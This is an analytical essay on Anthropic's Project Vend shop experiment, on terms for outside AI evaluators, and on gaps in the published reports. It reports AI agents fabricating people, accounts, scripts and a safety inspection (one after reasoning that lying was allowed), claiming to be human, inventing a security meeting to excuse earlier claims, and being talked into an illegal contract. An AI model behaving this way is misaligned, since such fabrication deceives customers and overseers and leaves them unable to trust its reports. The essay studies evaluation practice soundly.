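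Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. Less than four months earlier, METR had reported that OpenAI approved a whole post, so either the practice had changed or OpenAI was describing only the new kind of evaluation.

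Anthropic published its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

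Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

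The first tier creates an awkward incentive. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights to publish after the current review. SecureBio therefore has to satisfy Anthropic both to release this report and to gain the right to release the next one without asking.

On 16 November, OpenAI followed with agreements for a first phase with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's account of its terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

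Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI control over one important kind of evidence, but readers would see repeated refusals and could draw inferences from them.

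Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised, because evaluators get access tailored to each project rather than the access an employee has. METR now works inside both companies, so whatever rule the negotiators agreed on evidently allows one organisation to work with two rivals.

The published terms differ most in whether the developer can stop a report, and in what the evaluator can do about a cut:

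| Arrangement | Can the developer block the report? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator disclose about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Yes, by refusing written approval | No limit in the excerpt | Nothing in the excerpts about this |
| METR on the Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | No such right in the published terms | Any non-public information | Whether important information is missing |
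| Anthropic's first tier, October 2026 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's third tier, October 2026 | No | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | No such right reported | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | How removals affect its conclusions |

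### When review is justified, and what keeps it honest

Developers have good reason to read a draft, because details of a model's training or computing power would help competitors, and an evaluator with deep access may not know which details those are. But a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, METR could tell readers that the agents' transcripts were extremely long, but OpenAI removed some of the figures.

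Security is another reason to withhold details, for evaluators as well as developers. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, summarises an argument by its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but hold back details such as datasets on weapons or techniques for breaking a model's safeguards. An office shop involves milder risks, but publishing the exact messages that got free goods from an agent would help strangers try them elsewhere.

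Staff privacy is also a concern, because Project Vend's records include employees' messages to Claudius. Employees who agreed to buy snacks from an AI did not necessarily agree to be named in a published account of their attempts to cheat it. A host can reasonably ask for names to be removed without having a right to change the analysis. It can also reasonably check a report's facts. For example, Petersson misremembered which Claude model had run the first shop, and Anthropic could easily have corrected that.

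One objection to developer approval is that it lets a developer shape a report on its own model. Even without refusing permission, the developer can ask for a gentler opening or a more prominent account of its improvements, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to agree. Readers would trust the report more than the developer's own announcement because it carries an outside organisation's name, although the developer had shaped both.

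Narrow grounds for redaction answer part of this objection. If the contract lists the categories in advance, a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing result has to claim falsely that it falls into one of them. The evaluator's right to comment publicly on redactions makes this risky, because the evaluator can tell readers that a cut was unjustified. Apollo's terms also explicitly forbid removing a finding because it is unfavourable. That rule would be hard to enforce if the evaluator could not tell anyone that the developer had broken it.

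These arrangements protect a report's findings better than its emphasis. A simple remedy would be to let the developer comment, but have the evaluator alone decide how to respond and disclose any substantial changes it makes as a result. The August 2026 report partly does this, since METR told readers that OpenAI's feedback had affected emphasis and tone, but not which passages had changed.

Rights over the text also don't help with decisions made before the report is written. The developer picks the evaluator, and in the Hugging Face case it also set the dates. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though Clubic notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its regulator, Anthropic can decide which firms to admit and which to promote to a higher tier.

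Several parties have proposed standards to close these gaps. Anthropic asks for evaluators who have relevant expertise and are financially and operationally independent of the company, and says they must have enough access and be free to publish. OpenAI said in September that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026) reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent reviews and protection for evaluators against retaliation. It adds that the White House accord signed by AI companies in September gives no clear instructions on how to carry out such reviews.

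All of these arrangements are voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of American legislation. Depending on how it was written, such a law could take the decision to admit evaluators away from the developer.

Even the best published terms would have limited use in Project Vend, because they protect an evaluator that writes its own report, and Anthropic wrote both reports on the shop. A right to contest redactions does little for a firm that is not the author. Andon Labs would instead need the right to publish its own account of the shop and to release the traces that support it.

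## How Anthropic's two reports present the results

Anthropic wrote both reports on its office shop and published them on its own website. It labeled each report "Policy" and "Frontier Red Team", the name of a group that studies what the most capable AI models mean for national security. Andon Labs ran the shop day to day, but the reports describe it only in Anthropic's words.

### Whose words they are

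Anthropic's first report, dated 27 June 2025, begins "We let Claude manage an automated store in our office", and "we" means Anthropic throughout. Anthropic "partnered with" Andon Labs, a safety company. The report names no individual author, and Anthropic thanks only Andon Labs in the acknowledgments. A later version of the page gives that closing section the heading "Authors & acknowledgements".

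The second report is less clear about who "we" refers to. Anthropic wrote that "we and our partners at Andon Labs" made adjustments for the new phase, but most later sentences use only "we", including those about giving Claudius tools and a manager and prompting it to follow procedures. The acknowledgements at the end state that Andon built the hardware and software, so a reader who stops before then could easily credit Anthropic's engineers with tools that Andon made. Anthropic also thanks four people by name there, but the report does not identify an author.

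Anthropic's two reports quote the agents at length, and a few of the company's employees, but include no quotes or assessment from Andon Labs, the firm that watched the agents most closely. Anthropic itself reviews its model's first month, under the heading "Claude's performance review".

### The first month

Anthropic first described what Claudius did "well (or at least not poorly)". When a customer asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. After someone jokingly requested a tungsten cube, it began selling metal novelties. It also turned down orders for sensitive items and refused to explain how to make harmful substances. Anthropic counts this as resistance to jailbreaks, but the refusals concerned dangerous requests, and the same customers easily persuaded Claudius to lower its prices.

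Anthropic's list of failures is longer. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and so lost money on goods that could have earned a high margin. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin.

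Claudius also handed out discount codes to people who asked for them on Slack, let others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up "99% of your customers". Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

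Anthropic concluded that Claudius "did not reliably learn from these mistakes". It may have relapsed because it gave in to whoever asked next, or because its decision never made it into the notes it used as memory. Anthropic mentions both weaknesses elsewhere in the report but doesn't say which one caused the relapse. They need different fixes, since a better memory would not help an agent that remembers its policy but drops it under pressure.

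The shop lost money. Anthropic blamed the steepest fall in the shop's net value on the purchase of many metal cubes that Claudius later sold for less than it had paid. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* described the same chart differently, as a decline after the cube purchase, a brief recovery, and then a sharp drop as Claudius tried to boost sales. Whether the purchase itself caused the fall depends on how the chart values unsold stock. Vending-Bench counts unsold goods at their wholesale price, so buying them leaves net worth unchanged and any loss appears when the agent sells them. If the office shop kept its books the same way, the fall came from Claudius's selling prices, not the purchase.

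### 31 March to 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When an Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius became "quite irked", in Anthropic's words, and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

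The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. According to The Decoder, Claudius messaged an employee named Connor on Slack to say it was at the vending machine and describe its outfit. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

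It was 1 April, and Claudius eventually explained its behaviour as the result of an April Fool's joke. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security, which never took place, at which it supposedly learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and stopped claiming to be a person.

Anthropic said it did not know "what exactly triggered the identity confusion" or how Claudius recovered. It suggested that the mild deceptions in the set-up, such as passing Slack messages off as email, might have contributed. Andon's Backlund has since described another possible factor, his own curt replies to the agent's formal messages. The published instructions may also have contributed, although this is an inference. They told Claudius that it was a "digital agent", but also described it as one would a person, as the owner of a business with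 a name, an email address and a "home office".

Anthropic did not predict from this one example that the economy would be full of such crises. It did present the episode as an illustration of how unpredictable models are in "long-context settings", meaning when they work from a very long history. The evidence that the long history caused the episode is thin. Anthropic did not compare this run with shorter ones, and Backlund and Petersson had found almost no link between full memories and collapses in their simulations. The quarrel with Andon may have mattered more than the length of the history.

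The recovery is also less reassuring than it sounds. Claudius stopped making false claims about the blazer because it invented a meeting with security that excused its earlier claims, not because staff had explained why it had to be software. It recorded the invented meeting in the notes it would later consult.

### What improved in the second phase, and what did not

By December 2025 the shop, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", was doing better. Anthropic reported that, across all sites combined, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. In ordinary dealings with honest customers, Claudius now found goods reliably and priced them to make a profit. Many of the T-shirts and other custom products made a decent profit, as did some kinds of tungsten cube. Hats with the shop's own brand sold very cheaply, and Anthropic was "not entirely sure why".

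Requiring Claudius to research a product before quoting a price raised its quoted prices and lengthened its quoted delivery times, making both more realistic. This is some of the better evidence in the second report because the rule targets the mistake that had lost money on the cubes. The evidence is limited, though, because the shop's models, tools and number of sites all changed within a few months.

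The Decoder summarised the second report by calling the kiosk "now profitable". Anthropic does mention that the business had started to make money, but it also describes a shop that "cannot yet reliably make a profit on even the most in-demand items". That qualification appears in a joke about opening branches in New York and London too early, where a hurried reader could miss it.

Customers who set out to cause trouble could still do so. The engineer who wanted to lock in a price for January onions got a detailed offer from Seymour Cash for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier in January, and one side would then pay the other the difference between the market price and the agreed one. The shop would not have handled any onions, so the contract was a bet on their price. At 80 cents, the top of the price range Cash had found, the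 shop would have owed the engineer $60. The sum was small, but the 1958 law bans this kind of contract.

Claudius had two bad ideas for dealing with the reported thefts. It first asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no way to find out who they were. It then offered a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected, Claudius replied that the offer "would need CEO approval anyway".

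Cash's appointment also went wrong. Staff were voting on a name for the new manager, and one of them, Mihir, proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. When the colleague suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic described such exchanges as showing "concerning levels of naïveté".

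### "We would not hire Claudius"

That sentence comes early in the first report's verdict and is blunt for a company describing its own model. A few paragraphs later, Anthropic wrote that the same experiment suggests AI middle-managers are "plausibly on the horizon", though it acknowledged that this might seem counterintuitive.

The two statements are compatible, because one is about a particular agent in spring 2025 and the other is a forecast. To support the forecast, Anthropic argued that many of Claudius's failures had fixable causes and said it expected general improvements in models to help. It also pointed out that an AI manager need not be perfect to be adopted, as long as it matches a person's performance at lower cost in some cases.

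The second phase at least partly supports the first two steps, since the shop improved after Anthropic and Andon changed the tools and the models. The third step needs a comparison of costs, which Anthropic did not offer. The shop was also an easy test of management. Anthropic seems to use "middle-manager" to mean an AI that tells people what to order and stock, and the people taking Claudius's orders worked for Andon Labs, which wanted the experiment to run. Ordinary staff might argue or leave. The second phase then put an AI, Cash, in charge of another AI, and Anthropic judged that Cash "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance".

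Noor Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, disputed Anthropic's claim that Claudius had been close to success. She thought everything about the trial showed how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. She had reason to object to the claim. The summary at the top of Anthropic's first report includes the phrase "how close it was to success", but the shop lost money, and the only support for the claim is Anthropic's view that the faults were fixable. Anthropic's index for 2025 shows that the Frontier Red Team's own blog lists the study with almost the same summary but without those words, which makes that version easier to defend. Al-Sibai's broader conclusion is less well supported, because a single month with one model could not establish what AI can manage, and the later figures were better.

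Anthropic also pairs two such claims in the second report, writing that agents are "on the cusp" of roles such as running a business by themselves, but that "we're not there yet". Its main evidence for the first claim is the improved margins, and its evidence for the second is the help its agents still needed from people. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the improvement may have come from its staff growing tired of pressing for discounts, which a shop open to the public couldn't count on.

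Andon's Petersson has been more optimistic than Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports him telling a conference of chief operating officers in June 2026 that after six months the machine "was doing so well that it started to become a bit boring", and that a year on he didn't think humans could do much better. Six months after the opening would be autumn 2025, part of the period in which Anthropic says the agents needed a great deal of human support. Anthropic also found that having an AI shop in the office had become "surprisingly normal". But it wrote in the first report that Claudius fell short of a human manager in several ways, and it did not compare Claudius with a real shopkeeper in either report, so neither supports Petersson's claim about humans. His firm builds such systems, and he was advising the executives to let an AI run a copy of their company alongside the real one. Because the evaluator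 was more positive than the developer in this case, there is reason not to assume that an account by Andon would have been harsher.

### Tools, training and the blame

Anthropic wrote in the first report that many of Claudius's mistakes were "very likely the result of the model needing additional scaffolding". It cited its experience in other domains, where better tools and prompting had quickly improved models' performance. The Decoder wrote more sharply that Anthropic "blames" most of the failures on limited tools and lack of support. That word is a little unfair, because Anthropic also expected better models to fix some of the problems. However, its explanation shifts much of the fault from the model, which Anthropic sells, to the software around it, which Andon built.

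Anthropic also speculated in the first report that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. It classed this as a scaffolding problem because it thought stronger prompts could correct it, although a habit acquired in training is part of the model. Anthropic gave this explanation more weight in the second report, where it suspected that many of the problems stemmed from the training to be helpful, and that the agents therefore did business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

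That explanation fits the discounts, the free cube and perhaps the onion contract. It does not fit the Irn-Bru, because an agent eager to please would have sold the customer the drink. It also doesn't explain a made-up Venmo account or an offer to pay someone less than the minimum wage. Several of the episodes look more like failures to check facts than excessive kindness. Claudius believed an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, and it would have made the same mistake if it had been indifferent to the person making the claim.

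Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on the first report on his blog, was thinking about gullibility before he reached the results. When he read how Anthropic had set up the shop, he wondered whether its staff could be trusted not to trick the agent, and he then read that they had tricked it. His explanation covers the fake vote as well as the discounts, and it calls for a different remedy than niceness does. A sterner prompt should help if the agent is too nice, and Anthropic reports that better prompts did reduce unwise discounts. But an agent that cannot tell which of its customers' statements are true needs an independent way to check them, such as a list of who has actually voted.

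The two explanations also reflect differently on Anthropic. Excessive niceness is an exaggerated form of a quality Anthropic wants its models to have, while gullibility would worry a business considering letting Claude handle its money. Nobody at Anthropic has said that this influenced the wording, and it may not have, since the people who trained the model would naturally think of a plausible explanation based on its training.

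In the second report, Anthropic calls Claudius "a modified version of Claude", which overstates how much Claudius differs from the product. In the first report, Claudius was an instance of the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic confirms in the second that it had not trained a special model for shopkeeping. Anthropic and Andon modified the scaffold instead.

### The jokes

Both reports are deliberately funny. The caption under the first photograph of the shop is "The future as a mini-fridge". Anthropic introduces the identity episode by remarking that "things got pretty weird", discusses the onion contract under the heading "Rogue traders", and suggests that the popularity of its branded stress ball may reflect what it is like to work at an AI laboratory. Throughout, the reports portray Claudius as a keen but hapless junior employee who gets a performance review, gains colleagues and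 shifts responsibility to others.

The humour is useful because many more people will read about an AI in a blazer than about a drop in task reliability, and the strange details make the failures easy to remember. Alongside the jokes, Anthropic warned that odd behaviour could spread through an economy in which many agents share similar models and fail for similar reasons. It also compared Claudius's sudden suspicion of Andon with its alignment researchers' finding that models can be over-eager and too righteous, in ways that could put legitimate businesses at risk.

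But the comedy affects which faults readers notice. Anthropic prints a message from Seymour Cash to show how overdramatic the manager was. In it, Cash sets a revenue target of $15,000, reports $2,649.20 so far and gives the gap as $12,287.25, when it should be $12,350.80. Anthropic jokes about the tone and does not mention the error. Treating Claudius as a bumbling employee also makes it easy to forget that the same model was on sale to businesses at the time. The press repeated the joke even where it disputed the conclusion, with Al-Sibai calling the results hilarious.

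### How much it costs to publish a failure

Anthropic deserves credit for these reports, because the public could not see the shop and the company could have published nothing or waited for better figures. It disclosed the losses, the free cube and the invented account, and in the second report it admitted that hiring an AI manager, its own idea, may have made things worse. It also printed enough of the agents' messages for critics to dispute its interpretation, as Al-Sibai and Willison did with the first report. It published these messages even though competitors and customers are among the people who pay most attention to an AI company's failures.

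On the other hand, these failures did little harm. The losses came from a fridge, and the people affected were colleagues who enjoyed it. Anthropic proposed a remedy for most of the faults and six months later reported that the remedies were working. Someone who reads the two reports in order sees steady improvement, which is a favorable story for a company that sells models. This view is an inference from the reports and their reception. Anthropic need not have planned the effect, since people write more freely about mistakes that are funny and that they expect to fix.

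The inference explains some of the disclosures much better than others. Anthropic risked little by admitting the discounts on tungsten cubes. It risked more by reporting the onion contract, because two of its agents agreed to break the law before a customer stopped them, and a company choosing a model for its purchasing department might remember that. The identity episode is the hardest to dismiss as a low-risk disclosure, since Anthropic admitted that it had neither an explanation nor a fix.

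## What the reports leave out

Anthropic was frank about its shop's failures, but checking its conclusions also requires routine details, such as how much money the shop started with and how often people stepped in. The checklist used here to find missing details draws on published advice for testing AI agents and on the rules of medical journals, which have long dealt with companies that test their own products.

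### Where the checklist comes from

The closest thing to an official standard does not cover field experiments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out good practice for outside evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It covers tests that software can grade automatically, and for trials in real settings the network refers readers to a paper by university, non-profit and government researchers.

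In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) use the term "open-world evaluations" for long, messy, realistic tasks that researchers judge by closely reading what an agent did in a few runs. They surveyed ten, including Project Vend, and found that almost every published one lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs or a joint account of cost and results. They recommend supplying all four. They also advise experimenters to rehearse a trial and to have software monitor the agent while it works.

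The group followed its own advice in a trial where an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it. People intervened five times, and the researchers explain why they blame the agent for only one of the interventions, when it lost track of its login details. They also released the full logs, which show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. A shop is harder to document because it has many customers and no point at which the task is finished, but a report on one could still include most of these facts in a paragraph.

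*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, recommends a more detailed standard that covers the exact model and its settings, the prompts and tools around it, repeated trials, the frequency of interventions and the severity of failures. It also calls for companies with agents in long-term use to publish denominators, the totals readers need to interpret failure counts. If customers tricked an agent three times, for example, readers need to know whether they tried ten times or a thousand.

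Medical journals also have rules about disclosing the sponsor's role. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* is a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials. Its accompanying guidance, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, recommends that a report state who funded the trial, what part the funder played in the design, analysis and writing, and whether the funder controlled the final decision on any of these. Free drugs, equipment and services also count as support. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has similar rules in its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, under which authors should also declare any restrictions on publication and whether they had access to the data.

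The CONSORT guidance cites a review of 75 methodological studies, which found that industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often as other research. Part of that gap could arise because companies test products they already expect to work. The guidance also cites an analysis in which industry-funded trials exaggerated effects by 5% on average, a difference that chance could explain. Where the funder was likely to have influenced the trial, the exaggeration was 12%, and chance was a less likely explanation. These figures suggest that readers should be more concerned about a company's control over a trial than about its funding.

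Project Vend was not a randomised trial, so most of the thirty items do not apply to it. Anthropic also published both of its reports before Kapoor and colleagues published their advice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) set a precedent for marking reports against later rules by comparing three reports on new AI models with a checklist that appeared after them. Its stated aims were to find useful improvements and to learn which items are hard to meet. In the table below, "absent" means that a report omits a fact that no rule required Anthropic to include.

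### The two reports, item by item

Most of the nine items come from these standards. Starting capital and accounts are there because the shop's result was an amount of money.

| Item | Why readers need it | First report, June 2025 | Second report, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | To see what people told the agent to do | Partly given: an excerpt with placeholders | Absent: one new rule in paraphrase |
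| Starting capital | To judge how serious a loss was | Partly given: a chart of net value, no sum in the text | Absent: no sum in the text |
| Accounts | To work out the profit for themselves | Partly given: the same chart and a few prices | Partly given: charts of profit, and of sales and margins for 15 products |
| Labour and model costs | To see whether the shop could pay its way | Absent: a placeholder for the hourly fee | Absent |
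| Count of interventions | To separate the agent's work from people's | Absent | Absent: "a great deal of human support" |
| Number of runs | To tell a pattern from an accident | Given: one shop, one model, about a month | Partly given: models and sites, but pooled profits |
| Traces | To check episodes in context | Partly given: a few quoted messages | Partly given: several longer messages |
| Rule for choosing anecdotes | To know how typical an episode is | Absent | Absent |
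| Funding and review rights | To know who could shape the text | Absent | Absent: only Andon's purchase of an etching machine |

The first report gives one item in full and four in part. The second gives none in full and three in part, although it makes the larger claim, that changes to the shop turned it around. It includes more results, such as margins on individual products and figures on the CEO agent's decisions, but less about the conditions that produced them.

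Anthropic wrote in December that better prompts had reduced Claudius's unwise discounts and that "more aggressive prompting" had stopped the CEO from rambling all night, but readers can't find the wording of those prompts. Another business with an over-generous agent would want to copy them. A sceptic would want to know what else they forbade, because an agent that refuses every discount protects its margins but also refuses sensible ones.

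The main weakness in the second report's account of its runs is that the profit chart combines every site, so a good month in New York could hide a bad one in London. The shop also added machines during the phase. If new sites attracted keen first-time buyers, the combined figures could improve even if the original shop's did not. Separate lines for each site would show whether that happened.

The number of interventions matters even more, because neither company has explained what counts as one. Andon Labs wrote in its August 2025 safety report that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking it to consider whether its plans were feasible, works well against a constant flow of exploitative requests. Both Andon's staff and friendly customers gave such reminders. Someone counting only physical help would leave them out, yet they may determine whether the shop makes a profit that week.

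People can also affect a result by doing nothing. Andon describes a CEO agent that panicked when staff did not respond for a while to customers' refund requests. The agent wrote in capital letters of a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with practically meaningless notes and tasks. A useful log of interventions would therefore include when the agent asked for help and how long people took to answer.

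The survey by Kapoor and colleagues shows how a missing count can affect what others write. It lists the human role in Project Vend as "monitoring", although people did much more than that in the shop. It gives the same label to an Anthropic experiment in which Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer. The survey also lists the cost of Project Vend as not disclosed. The same table gives about $20,000 for the compiler, so Anthropic does sometimes disclose such figures.

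Anthropic does not explain how it chose which anecdotes to tell in full. It tells the stories of the onions, the security job and the false election, then says many others arose and only lists examples, such as staff trying to buy gold bars below the market price and persuading Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji. Most likely, it chose the onion contract because it makes a better story. That is a good reason for a writer, but readers can't judge from the selection how common such failures were.

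### The CEO agent's figures

The most precise numbers in either report concern Seymour Cash, the agent that Anthropic and Andon put in charge of Claudius, partly to stop it from giving money away. Anthropic reported that after Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash also turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

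Anthropic reported that Cash approved such requests from Claudius about eight times as often as it denied them, so a hundred refusals doesn't show that Cash was strict. With 100 denials, that ratio gives roughly 800 approvals out of 900 requests, or 89%. If there were more denials, there would be proportionally more approvals, and the percentage would stay the same.

Even this rate does not prove that Cash was too lenient, because some requests may have been reasonable, such as a refund for an order that never arrived. To judge Cash, a reader would need to know how many of the 800 were mistakes, and nobody has published a sample that would allow an estimate.

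The amounts of money are also missing. The published figures are consistent with the approved requests costing the shop an average of either $2 or $20 each. At those averages, 800 requests would have cost $1,600 or $16,000, and the higher total is more than the $15,000 in revenue that Cash had set as the target for a whole quarter.

Anthropic's other percentages have the same gap. It reported that while discounts fell, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled, and noted that refunds and credits give up the whole price of a sale. Whether customers got more or less from the shop overall depends on how common each concession was at the start. Two invented shops illustrate this. Both sell everything for $10, give 25% discounts and issue $10 credits, and in both the concessions change by the percentages Anthropic reported. The example excludes free items.

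| | Before the CEO | After the CEO | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with few discounts | 100 discounts, 20 refunds, 20 credits | 20 discounts, 60 refunds, 40 credits | $650 | $1,050 |
| Shop with many discounts | 1,000 discounts, 20 refunds, 20 credits | 200 discounts, 60 refunds, 40 credits | $2,900 | $1,500 |

The CEO increases the first shop's losses from concessions by over 60% and cuts the second shop's by nearly half. Anthropic's own shop could resemble either one. Anthropic did not publish the starting numbers, although it must have had them to calculate the changes.

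It is also unclear whether the reported changes are adjusted for sales growth. The business gained new machines during the second phase, and more sales bring more refunds even if the manager's standards stay the same. If sales doubled, growth alone would explain a doubling of store credits, and an 80% fall in discounts would be a 90% fall per sale. Anthropic's judgement that the shop may have made money in spite of its CEO is plausible, but readers cannot test it without the figures behind the percentages.

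Anthropic also printed the message in which Cash misstated the gap to its $15,000 target. The message's figure of 17.7% of the target is correct for revenue of $2,649.20, but the stated gap is $63.55 too small.

Cash may have taken its two figures at different times, with a few sales in between, or it may have subtracted wrong, as language models sometimes do. The first problem would call for a single up-to-date source of figures, and the second for a calculator. A reader could tell from the trace which it was, because the trace would contain the result of any tool that Cash used.

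An error of half a per cent does little harm in a small shop, but it matters more as a sign of how reliable the agents' own figures are. After a long night of messages with Claudius, Cash claimed to have gone from nothing to $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents. Anthropic reported machines only in the United States and Britain. Its charts may come from the checkout records, in which case the agents' exaggerations would not affect them, but neither report names the source.

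### What Andon Labs disclosed in August 2025

Andon's safety report came out between Anthropic's two and covers a larger group of shops. It describes seven machines at several companies, with six language models, more than 500 users and more than $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 per machine and $28 per user. Andon did not say when the machines opened, so readers can't calculate weekly sales. It warned that the $14,000 was not profit, and its admission that no agent had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" is plainer than anything in Anthropic's reports.

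It also printed longer extracts from the agents' records. In the case that was nominally the most expensive, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was holding the $1 "happy hour" in which it also sold a Cybertruck. A customer Andon calls Mark asked whether he could pay now and choose something later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, "Ben", then asked for a thousand of these credits for $1,000. The agent first replied that he would get $1,000 of credit, which would have cost the shop nothing. When Ben told it to do the sum properly, it agreed that he was buying $50,000 of credit and called this an incredible investment in the business.

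Moments later the agent let Ben pay the $1,000 bill out of the credit he had just bought, which left him with $49,000. After $13 of happy-hour orders, his balance was $48,987. Throughout, the agent was putting scores for trust and business at the top of its messages because a customer had asked it to. Andon thought the agent prioritized those scores over profit.

Andon describes the result as a direct loss of $49,000, which is the face value of the credit. The shop would lose that much only if Ben spent it all and the shop had the goods to give him. The sum is three and a half times the total sales of all seven machines. Andon reports that the agent later cancelled its happy-hour orders, but not whether it also cancelled the credit. In a message asking Andon for guidance, the agent counted Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash and gave its balance as about $1,001. If Ben paid with credit,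 the shop received no cash. He may have paid real money at some other point, or the agent may have believed in a payment that never happened. Readers cannot tell which, because Andon shortened the conversations for clarity.

In another case, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 told Backlund that it used a script to log in to Andon's Amazon account, fill the cart and stop at the last page so that a person could place the order. No such script existed. When Backlund asked for details, the agent made up the script's name, inputs and outputs. He told it that lying could lead to intense monitoring, a replacement model or a permanent shutdown. The agent then offered to stop preparing carts in advance, without admitting that it had never prepared any, and asked somebody to order a $299 Apple Watch.

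Without the agent's reasoning, a reader might take the imaginary script for honest confusion. Andon did print the reasoning in a third case, in which Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, for the latest monthly safety inspection of its vending machine. No such document existed. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had no file and could not send email, considered whether its policy allowed it to fabricate data, and concluded that the policy did not forbid it. It then sent Petersson a made-up link and a summary dated 31 July 2025 that reported no fire hazards, and falsely said it had emailed him the full document.

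This is much better evidence of deception than the final message alone, because the agent had considered that the link might not be real and sent it anyway. But the extract leaves out Petersson's original request and begins with him asking whether the agent had found the document yet. He had also asked for something that did not exist, which is a fair way to test an agent's honesty but provides little evidence of how often it lies to customers with ordinary questions.

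Andon gave readers some help in judging how typical these cases are. It wrote that false statements about orders were mostly unintentional, but that it had also seen several cases closer to deliberate deception. Nearly all of the latter, it said, involved making something up to please a customer. It also listed behaviors it had looked for and not found, such as agents collecting sensitive information or refusing a shutdown. These remarks don't replace numbers, but Anthropic's reports have no equivalent.

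Andon's report has the fullest extracts of the three but the least information about each shop. Overall, it covers the nine items no better than Anthropic's June report did. It gives partial information on accounts, runs, traces and the choice of anecdotes, and omits the prompts, starting balances, costs, number of interventions, who paid and who could review the text.

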